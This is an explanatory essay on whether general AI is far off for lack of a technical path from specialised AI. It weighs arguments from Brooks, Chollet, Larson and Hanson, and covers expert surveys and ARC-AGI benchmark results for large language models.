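# Is general AI far off because no technical path leads to it from specialised AI?

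## What does the argument claim?

People often argue that a machine with general intelligence must be far off, because today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems are specialised and nobody knows a technical route from them to such a machine. Many of them add that any route would be gradual, so people would see general AI coming well before it arrived.

The argument is that general AI is far off, not that it is impossible. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, has defended it publicly since at least 2014. He assumes that general AI is possible in principle, and writes in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI that he would never have entered the field otherwise (Brooks 2017).

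### Terms

Specialised AI, also called narrow AI, is built or trained for one kind of task and cannot apply its skill to another kind until its makers rebuild or retrain it. A standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Brooks points out that Deep Blue could not cope with a small change in the rules of chess, which a good human player can do. General AI (often AGI, for artificial general intelligence) would match people across most cognitive tasks, including ones it had not been prepared for. It could learn chess, then a newly invented variant of chess, then bookkeeping.

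"Strong AI" has two senses. Many writers use it to mean general AI, as it does here, but the philosopher John Searle used it for a machine that has a mind. On Searle's view, a system might match people at every cognitive task and still have no mind, so a forecast about one kind of strong AI need not hold for the other. Brooks, one of the sceptics, wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that "sentient volitional intelligence" was most likely centuries away. He was answering fears of malevolent machines, which he thought would need wants, intentions and a deep understanding of people as well as ability. A machine that only did the work of an accountant or a chemist would be a less demanding goal.

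A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text, then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The LLMs behind ChatGPT can translate a letter, explain a chess opening and repair a computer program without being retrained between tasks. They therefore do not fit the definition of specialised AI well, but this does not show that they are general.

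A paradigm is a basic design and training method that many systems share. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is a paradigm, and the LLM is a narrower paradigm within it. Scaling means improving a system by using more computation, data and parameters with much the same method. For example, OpenAI kept most of the design of GPT-2 (2019) for GPT-3 (2020) but used more than a hundred times as many parameters. A sceptic can accept that scaling will keep making LLMs better and still think that general AI needs a paradigm nobody has invented yet.

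### The premises and what follows from them

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Present AI systems are specialised.
2. Nobody has a credible path from them to general AI. A path here is a sequence of technical steps that informed people could state and expect to work.
3. Without a known path, general AI is far off.
4. Any path would be gradual: slightly weaker systems would come before each stronger one.
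5. Informed people would recognise a gradual approach in advance.

The conclusion that general AI is far off rests on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 supports premise 2, because if present systems were already nearly general, there would be little distance left for a path to cover. Premises 4 and 5 support only a different conclusion, that general AI will not take anyone by surprise. That could be true even if general AI were three years away, provided it came by steps that people could follow. General AI might also be two centuries off and still surprise people, by arriving within months of an unexpected discovery.

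The five premises do not support the further conclusion, which some people want, that there will be enough time to react. "Gradual" describes the order in which systems appear, not how quickly they appear, so the warning might be long or short. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make a similar point in *AI Risk Skepticism* about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They note that even a "soft" takeoff might last only ten or twenty years, which they regard as little time for changes that would affect so many parts of society at once.

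The forecast depends mostly on premise 3, which its defenders rarely argue for separately. Not knowing how to do something doesn't establish how long it will take. The economist David Friedman, in Cato Unbound's *Predictions Aren't Very Reliable, Including about AI* (2018), divides the problem into hardware and software. At the rate of improvement he saw then, a computer with roughly the power of a human brain should arrive within a few decades. But nobody knows how or when anyone could write the program, or whether it can be written at all, so Friedman concludes that it might come next week, next century or never. On this reasoning, premise 2 supports a very wide range of dates, not only distant ones.

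Brooks nearly concedes this. In the 2014 article where he suggests "centuries", he also calls the time scale a completely open question. He cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts did no better than laypeople and the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. He concludes that everyone is guessing, which would make his own "centuries" a guess too.

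Brooks makes a fair case against using the speed of recent progress to predict general AI without a known technical path to it. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year between 2003 and 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Had the trend held, the 2017 model would have had 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of that year had 256. The doubling stopped because customers could already carry all their music and no longer demanded more storage. Brooks adds that AI has no underlying physical process that would produce breakthroughs on a schedule. But the lack of a schedule weakens confident predictions that general AI is far off as much as confident predictions that it is near.

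### Who argues this way

All five premises appear in Brooks's 2017 essay. He calls the AI systems of the day "incredibly narrow", says that people have "no real idea yet how to build" a general one, and thinks the field is much further from knowing how than many commentators suppose. He also expects progress to be gradual and to give people notice. "We will not suddenly be surprised by the existence of such super intelligences," he writes, because somewhat less intelligent machines would come first and people would adjust to them along the way.

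Brooks's evidence for premise 1 is out of date. He described image-labelling systems that could caption a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park but could not say what shape a Frisbee is, or whether a person can eat one. Current LLMs answer such questions easily. They can also explain a page of code, which by his account no program in 2017 could do as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Anyone defending premise 1 now has to restate it as a claim about what LLMs still lack. Brooks has not become much more impressed by AI. In a blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports Brooks's view that AI is not about to replace scientists or eliminate coding as a job. These forecasts are about work and don't establish how far off general AI is.

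Other sceptics accept parts of the argument. Erik Larson, a computer scientist who wrote a book against the idea that general AI is inevitable, accepts premise 2. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who draw on an article by William Dembski, Larson holds that no clear path exists at present because researchers have neglected the hard work general AI would need in favour of practical applications. His explanation is that there is a kind of inference that he thinks current methods cannot perform. This is related to an older objection, known as the first-step fallacy, that early success on a problem need not be the start of a route to its solution.

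The machine learning researcher Michael Littman is closer to premise 4. In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, he called the development of vastly superhuman intelligence "an evolutionary process" that would involve changes in society as well as in machines, and said that such changes take time. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in The Guardian in 2014 that the gulf between modern computing and human-level AI is as wide as the one between present space flight and practical faster-than-light travel.

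Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel goes further than premise 2 requires. Known physics gives strong reasons to think that nothing can travel faster than light. But the human brain shows that a physical object can have general intelligence, although its existence doesn't show how to build another.

### A path that nobody knows and everybody can describe

Premise 2 is in tension with premise 4, since someone who does not know the path to general AI may not know whether progress along it will be sudden or smooth. If present systems lack a single idea, the machines that researchers build in the year after someone has it might be far more capable than those of the year before. Progress will probably be smooth if what they lack is forty modest improvements. Ruling out the first case requires knowing something about what is missing, and according to premise 2 nobody knows much about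 that.

Brooks's essay says that the success of deep learning was thirty years in the making and that nobody saw it coming. He allows for more such events, in which neglected lines of research "suddenly fuel a rapid step increase" in what many AI applications can do. He later says that superintelligence will not come as a surprise. Both claims could be true, because a large step in performance could still stop well short of superintelligence. But someone who expects unpredictable steps should give a reason for thinking that none of them will produce superintelligence.

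One could look for such a reason outside AI research. Brooks points to how slowly new machinery spreads. Factories in 2017 still ran on a type of controller that dates from 1968, and self-driving cars were not in general use thirty years after a German team's autonomous van had covered 20 kilometres of public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. This is good evidence that deployment takes decades, but weaker evidence about invention, because a general AI could exist in a laboratory long before any factory used it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress relies instead on competition among developers. Either way, premise 4 needs separate support, because not knowing the path to general AI provides none.

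### The forecast and the advice

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who defends research on AI safety, sorts objections to concern about AI into six groups in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). In the group on priorities, he gives separate entries to "Too Far", to the expectation that a soft takeoff will leave time to prepare, and to "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI". The separation is useful, but the soft takeoff entry is not quite premise 4, because by takeoff he means the passage from general AI to superintelligence, whereas premise 4 concerns the approach to general AI. Brooks and Littman's remarks about gradual change were also about superintelligence, so they are only indirect evidence of what the two expect before that point.

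Yampolskiy replies to the objection about the missing path with "This may be true". He then says that it resembles the "Too Far" objection and that people will need all the available time to develop safety mechanisms. Treating the two objections as alike assumes premise 3, since a missing path resembles a long distance only if one implies the other. He adds that the best systems of the time did not yet seem to be hitting limits as developers made them larger, which bears on the forecast. His concession deserves more weight than his rebuttals, most of which are a few sentences long. He had little motive to concede the point, since he compares some AI sceptics to people who deny climate change and openly declares an interest in the growth of his own field.

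In 2023, he and Ambartsoumean moved the argument about the missing path from the discussion of priorities to a group headed "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". They again allowed that the claim may be true, but disputed that being unsure is a reason not to worry.

"General AI is far off" is a forecast, and "there is no need to prepare for it" is a recommendation that requires further premises about what resources preparation needs, how long it takes and whether it can succeed. In 2014 Brooks moved quickly from the forecast to the recommendation, telling readers to relax and calling worry about malevolent AI an immense waste of time. Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, added the premise that attention to runaway AI takes attention away from climate change and bioterrorism.

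Littman's reason is different and does not depend on when general AI arrives. He thought it "futile" to study the safety of general AI seriously without understanding general AI, and compared the attempt to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. If he is right, premise 2 alone makes detailed preparation pointless, even if general AI is close. Yampolskiy is willing to grant a distant forecast for the sake of argument, but gives the opposite advice, because making such a machine safe may take longer than building it. A distant forecast is also compatible with caution. Winfield compared human-level AI to faster-than-light travel in an August 2014 article, whose one-line summary in the Guardian's archived listing, *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, includes the words "We need to be cautious".

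## Why might success at specialised tasks not lead to general AI?

Programs have beaten the best people at chess, at a television quiz and at Go. Some philosophers and AI researchers have long argued that it is a mistake to count such wins as progress towards general AI. It is natural to count them that way, though, and anyone who does will find premise 2 strange, because the field seems to be moving along a path that, according to premise 2, nobody has.

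### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation, called the mistake the first-step fallacy. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research for decades, took up the term. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) describes it as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum towards AI since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing brings the monkey a few metres closer, but it can't take the monkey past the top of the tree or teach it anything that helps with building a rocket.

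In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that she blames for overconfident forecasts. The first is the assumption that success at a specialised task is a first step towards general AI. Her examples of such supposed steps include Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3.

Deep Blue is the clearest example of a specialised success that did not lead to general AI. It played chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, a method that is useful for little besides similar board games. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell had written that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People need these abilities to play well, and it had seemed that a program would too. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the researchers'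 knowledge transferred no better than the program did, because they had learned how to build a chess machine but almost nothing about human thought. Chollet sees no clear path from playing chess to general abilities, even though a person with general abilities can learn chess.

Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. IBM called it a first step into a new era of computing, and one of its executives said Watson could read all the health-care texts in the world in seconds. Mitchell objects to the word "read". A person who can read a quiz clue can usually also read a hospital leaflet and say what a patient should do next. Watson's skill at finding short answers to clues did not give it that ability. IBM marketed Watson to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment, with disappointing results, and sold much of its health business in 2022. Products fail for many reasons, so Watson is a less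 clear example than Deep Blue.

According to Mitchell, such wins impress people so much because people judge a machine by the tasks they themselves find hard, which are often not the ones that are hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades, which children play, would be much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

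A success at a specialised task is evidence that general AI is near only if the success was more likely in a world where general AI is near than in one where it is far. IBM could have built Deep Blue in either world, because fast computers and a good search method were enough. So Deep Blue's win in 1997 should have left people's estimates of when general AI would arrive roughly unchanged, neither earlier nor later. Inferring from the win that general AI was near would be a fallacy, but general AI could still have been near.

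Some early successes do turn out to be steps towards more capable AI. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected successors of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network, to walk, talk, see and write. Mitchell rightly cites the report as an early case of overconfidence, but she also describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks, some of which now talk and write. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few kinds of problem a perceptron could solve. A critic at the time would have had good grounds to deny that it was a step towards machines that talk and write, but would have been wrong.

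### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his paper, explains why people misread skill in machines. In humans, skill at chess is good evidence of general ability, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. A machine's developers can give it the skill in two other ways.

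A system can succeed at a specialised task because its programmer built in the knowledge the task requires. For example, a programmer could make a chatbot by writing a fixed reply to every question that customers might ask. The chatbot would answer well but could do nothing else. Its answers would come from the intelligence of the programmer, who could go on to work on a different problem.

The other way to reach high skill at one task is to supply data. Chollet imagines a program that stores game situations in a table, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one and playing its move. If developers can generate as many examples as they like, as they can for any video game, the program will eventually play as well as they want, but it will be useless at the next game. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years'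 worth of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The program could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Both methods can raise skill without changing generality. Chollet therefore proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Take two systems with the same built-in knowledge, and give them the same amount of practice on tasks that neither has met. The more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. His formal definition has weights and averages over many tasks and courses of training, but for a system that reaches a set level of skill on one task its core is roughly this:

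intelligence = difficulty of generalisation ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalisation is harder when the test situations differ more from what the system practised on. Suppose two systems reach the same level at the same unfamiliar game. Each started with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needed 10 units of experience and the other needed 190. The score is divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, which is 20 for the first system and 200 for the second, so the first scores ten times as high even though the two play equally well.

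The tasks must be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers can solve the tasks themselves and write the solutions into the program, as happened when researchers first had computers take intelligence tests.

People who build AI systems have often complained that critics change the standard for intelligence once a machine meets it. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, critics replied that this was not thinking. Chollet answers that there had been thinking, but the researchers had done it while writing the program. This answer is fair if the critic can say beforehand what would count as intelligence in the machine, and Chollet is one of the few who have tried.

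Unlike Dreyfus, who had doubts about a continuum, he describes a spectrum that starts with systems that handle only new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Further along are systems that cope with a whole field of activity, such as making coffee in any kitchen. At the far end are systems that can take on entirely new kinds of task, as people do. He thinks that AI has slowly moved along this spectrum since the 1950s, and that skill at a particular game is a poor measure of its progress. In 2019 he placed deep learning near the start, but he left open whether later methods derived from it might generalise better.

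### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's paper also introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made up of coloured-grid puzzles similar to those in some intelligence tests. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must construct the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. In one puzzle, a diagonal line has to continue until it hits a red obstacle and rebounds. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often. The test-taker has three tries at each answer, and every cell must be correct.

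To limit the advantage of built-in knowledge, the puzzles rely only on ideas that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, and the basics of counting and geometry. They contain no words or pictures of real things. To limit the advantage of extra training data, Chollet made each of the 1,000 puzzles different. He did not generate most of them with a program, because anyone who worked out how the program operated could have solved every puzzle it produced. He released 400 puzzles for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept another 200 private.

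People need no practice for the test. Three people with high IQs, a very small group, tried the puzzles, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. Chollet reports that a typical person can solve most of them. In contrast, a table like the one of stored game moves would not contain the answers, because every puzzle has its own rule.

ARC turned a philosophical complaint into a test, and systems based on LLMs now solve nearly all the puzzles in this first version. Chollet argued that skill on known tasks is little evidence of generality. He never claimed that these systems couldn't solve the puzzles, and he didn't predict how long machines would fail at unknown tasks.

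### Abductive inference

In his version of premise 2, Erik Larson thinks the missing ability is abduction, which logicians distinguish from deduction and induction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the pipes in a house are lead, then the kitchen pipe is lead. Induction goes from cases to a rule, as when a plumber tests thirty pipes and concludes that the rest are lead too. Abduction goes from an observation to a likely explanation, as when a householder sees a damp patch on the ceiling and suspects the bathroom pipe above it. The patch does not prove that there is a leak, and the householder never considers most of the countless other possible explanations.

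Larson argues that early rule-based AI programs performed deduction, that machine learning performs induction, and that no combination of the two amounts to abduction. People rely on abduction all the time, to follow a conversation or to notice that something is wrong, so general AI would need it. Larson holds that nobody can program abduction because nobody has a theory of how it works.

The claim that there is no theory is too strong. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport answers a similar suggestion from other critics of AI by citing work on abductive logic from the early 1990s onwards. One of the papers he lists, by Jerry Hobbs and colleagues, treats the interpretation of language as abduction. In such systems, people write down the rules and the assumptions that the program may make, and the program looks for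 the set of assumptions with the lowest total penalty that would explain its input. Larson can reply that this covers only the choice between explanations, and that it is harder to think of the right one when nobody has supplied a list.

A machine might be able to perform abduction even if no one has a theory of it. Evolution produced brains that perform abduction, and no theory guided the process. Developers of deep networks also get results that they cannot explain. Mitchell quotes Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who called the work "a kind of alchemy", and Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly without understanding feathers. Larson's argument rules out first understanding abduction and then writing the program, but researchers might still train a large network and find that it can do abduction. Without a theory, though, they could not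 know in advance whether this would work, so the argument does count against anyone who is sure that it would.

### A claim of impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They hold that general AI will never exist. Rapaport lays out their argument, which runs as follows:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
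2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, and for that engineers need a model that predicts the brain's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system.
5. General AI is therefore impossible.

In the technical sense used here, a "complex" system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging that behaviour over time and space loses information. Landgrebe and Smith say that no predictive model will fit data from such a system. They count language among these systems and argue that conversations have no stable distribution from which to draw adequate training material.

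Rapaport's main objection is to step 4. "Cannot" might mean that nobody knows how to do it yet, or that it is logically impossible. The conclusion needs the second meaning. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate what they mean with the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but they offer no comparable proof of their own claim. They write of "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model, and to rule out new kinds of mathematics they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible, and calls them algorithmic.

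He also rejects step 3. Emulating a brain means reproducing its behaviour by the same internal procedure, whereas simulating it means reproducing that behaviour by any procedure. General AI needs only a simulation, which can be inexact. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver is. They count a failure to understand a pun against machines, but people miss puns too. A system would only have to perform within the range of human ability, and people do that with very incomplete models of the world. This objection is stronger than the one to step 4, because it would hold even if someone proved that complex systems can't be predicted exactly.

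One of their more specific claims already looks doubtful. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation, taken as a whole. Rapaport says that ChatGPT arguably does this, although he denies that it understands what it produces.

He compares their reasoning to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He does not claim to know how to build general AI. In 2023 he thought statistical methods would not be enough by themselves, and that developers would have to combine them with older methods that represent knowledge in explicit symbols. Someone could accept his whole reply and still believe that no credible path to general AI exists.

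### Hanson's estimate of the distance

Dreyfus, Mitchell, Chollet and Larson give reasons to doubt that general AI is near, but none of these reasons implies how far off it is. The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to estimate the distance after returning to a conference in his old field in 2012. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that research on probability in AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability over the previous twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. Several others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Until 2017 he kept asking experienced researchers he met, about fifteen in all, how much of that distance their subfield had covered in twenty years. He asked about the subfield as people had understood it twenty years earlier, because a later definition might favour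 whatever had gone well.

The calculation is simple. If a subfield covers a share *s* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same rate, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ *s* years, of which 20 have passed. At 10% this leaves 180 years and at 5% it leaves 380. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries. The answers varied far more than "5 to 10%" suggests:

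| Subfield | Respondent and year | Share covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1%, accelerating | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
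| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10%, accelerating | 180 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | 0 |

AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, has analysed these answers. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median of 372 years from 2020, which would put human-level AI in 2392. Mitchell's answer of 5% alone gives the same date, since it implies 380 years from 2012. In the summary on an older AI Impacts page, *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), only one respondent saw acceleration, but the table on that page, which includes later answers, marks four.

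A larger survey gave a very different result. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how far their areas had come since they started working in them. The same calculation, applied to 107 of the answers, gave a median of 36 years from 2020. Answers from the 69 people with less than ten years in their area implied 24 years, while those from the eight with at least twenty years implied 142. The veterans may have had a better sense of how slow the work is, but two thirds of all respondents said that progress was accelerating. If so, a long career includes many slow early years, which lower the average rate.

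Hanson's method depends heavily on the assumption that progress continues at a constant rate. Suppose that a subfield covers 5% of the distance to human level in its first twenty years and then doubles its pace every twenty years, so that the next three periods add 10%, 20% and 40%. It would reach human level less than 70 years after the first period, rather than the 380 years it would take at a constant pace.

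The calculation also treats subfields as separate, each moving at its own speed, and AI Impacts has to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. But Mitchell credits a single method, deep learning, with the major advances of the 2010s in speech recognition, machine translation, image recognition, game playing and protein folding. Such shared progress is hard to fit into a forecast that extrapolates each subfield from its own past.

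Another difficulty is that estimating how much of a path has been covered requires knowing roughly how long the path is. If premise 2 is true and nobody knows the path, Hanson's respondents did not know the total on which their 5% estimate was based. Defenders of the argument cannot easily use his figure to show that general AI is far off while also holding that the path is unknown.

Progress since then casts doubt on several of the answers. At Cardie's rate, natural language processing would by 2026 have come about a third of the way from its state in 1993 to human level. That is hard to reconcile with LLMs that draft contracts, translate novels and answer questions about both. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something important in the video,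 and current models do far better. LLMs can also solve many of the letter puzzles that Mitchell used to study analogy (if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?), though this is a small part of what she meant by analogical reasoning. Progress in robotic grasping has been less dramatic. But general AI may not require better robotic grasping if it only has to match people at cognitive tasks.

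In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, and in a later round of expert predictions, *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he said it probably won't arrive until 2150. He based the later forecast on his own experience of the first-step fallacy. In 1983 he read about dramatic new AI programs, gave up his graduate studies in physics and moved to Silicon Valley, convinced that machines would soon outdo people at most thinking. He has since concluded that such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". If he is right, the 5% estimates that researchers gave him are probably unreliable too.

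## Are large language models a path to general AI?

Large language models (LLMs) made premise 1, that present AI systems are specialised, much harder to defend. Before them, the natural plan for a general system was to build many specialised programs, such as a chess player, a translator and a reader of X-rays, and join them together. Nobody found a good way to do this. LLMs instead became broad because developers train one network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and many different skills help with that task. For example, working out what a computer program is for makes its next line easier to predict, and being able to read French makes it easier to predict the English translation of a French letter.

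The developers never write a translation component or need to list everything the model should be able to do, because its breadth of ability comes from the breadth of the text it is trained on. This differs from the pattern of Deep Blue, but it doesn't refute premise 2, because a system can be very broad and still fall short of general AI.

### The case for scaling

People who regard LLMs as a path to general AI can name its steps. Developers pre-train a model to predict text, and increasingly images and sound, using more computation and data each time. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Text prediction alone teaches a model to write like its sources, but rewarding correct results can make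 it better than them at some tasks. The developers also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, and let it work by itself for hours. Then they repeat the process with larger models and harder tasks.

In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post launching its leading model, OpenAI credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). OpenAI claims the model achieves state-of-the-art results in fields including software engineering, science and professional work.

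Some supporters add that LLMs need not be a complete path to general AI, because they may help researchers find whatever is missing. AI companies already use LLMs in research. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

So people can state a sequence of steps. It is a path in the sense of premise 2 only if informed people also expect the steps to work. In 2025, most of the researchers who answered a widely quoted survey did not expect them to.

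### What researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published a survey in a report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers, including Rodney Brooks. Of those who answered the question about scaling, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% probably describes considerably fewer than 475 people. Academics may know less about what companies are building, though corporate researchers have more reason to be optimistic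 about their employers' products.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. "Current AI approaches" covers everything in use, not only LLMs, so answering "unlikely" is more sceptical than doubting LLMs alone. But the question had no time frame and did not cover how much would have to change. A researcher who thought LLMs needed one more idea, and expected it within a year, would have answered "unlikely", as would one who expected general AI in 2150. Many respondents did have a particular addition in mind, since 61.8% estimated in answer to a separate question that older symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. The survey is good evidence that many researchers did not regard scaling alone as a path to general AI, but poor evidence about how long general AI will take.

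It is also from early 2025, and LLMs have improved a great deal since.

### The ARC scores

The foundation ARC Prize now runs Chollet's ARC test, which it calls ARC-AGI, and has added two harder versions.

| Version | Task | An early LLM score | A later LLM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Coloured-grid puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | about 3% (o3, 2025) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
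| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

LLMs took years to score well on the first version. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the large gain came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. On the third version, a model passed 50% after about six months.

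ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and how things behave, then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, which newspapers and bloggers have sometimes confused.

The two figures come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model has at each turn. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, a limit that would make a person play badly too. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long conversations so that the model can keep using its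 earlier work.

Memory made far more difference than extra reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", while its best result in the Standard harness was 62.7%, at the maximum setting. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The Standard figure is the right one for comparing different companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness matters, reporting a threefold gain from retaining Sol's reasoning and shortening its conversations. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a larger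 gain for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but the vendor is advertising its own harness.

The higher figure is arguably the fairer one for judging whether LLMs are a path to general AI, because the human players kept their memories too. ARC Prize, however, thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games even in the Standard harness. It calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

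### Learning on the job

People still disagree about what LLMs lack, despite the scores. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that LLMs have made no progress on six problems and that scaling will not solve them: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The ARC results make it very hard to believe that there has been no progress on generalisation, but the list is a fair guide to what sceptics now say. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a similar list from the AAAI panel, which also includes weak causal reasoning and the lack of a structured memory for past events.

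LLMs lack continual learning, which is lasting learning from experience after a system's release. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* explains that developers adjust a model's weights (its main parameters) during training and then freeze them, so later input doesn't change the model. If a manager corrects a new employee on Monday, the employee works differently on Tuesday, and after a year may be hard to replace. An LLM can use a correction only while the text of the correction is in its input.

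The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has done most to popularise this objection. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". In his view, large companies have not rebuilt their work around LLMs because it is hard to get ordinary human-like labour out of them, not because management is stuffy. In December 2025 Patel noted that AI companies were paying for training environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that the companies were wasting their money if the models would soon learn such things on the job, and that general AI was not imminent if they would not.

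An AI company might buy Excel training for its models because Excel skills sell this year, whatever it expects of next year's models. The spending is therefore weak evidence of what AI companies believe about future models.

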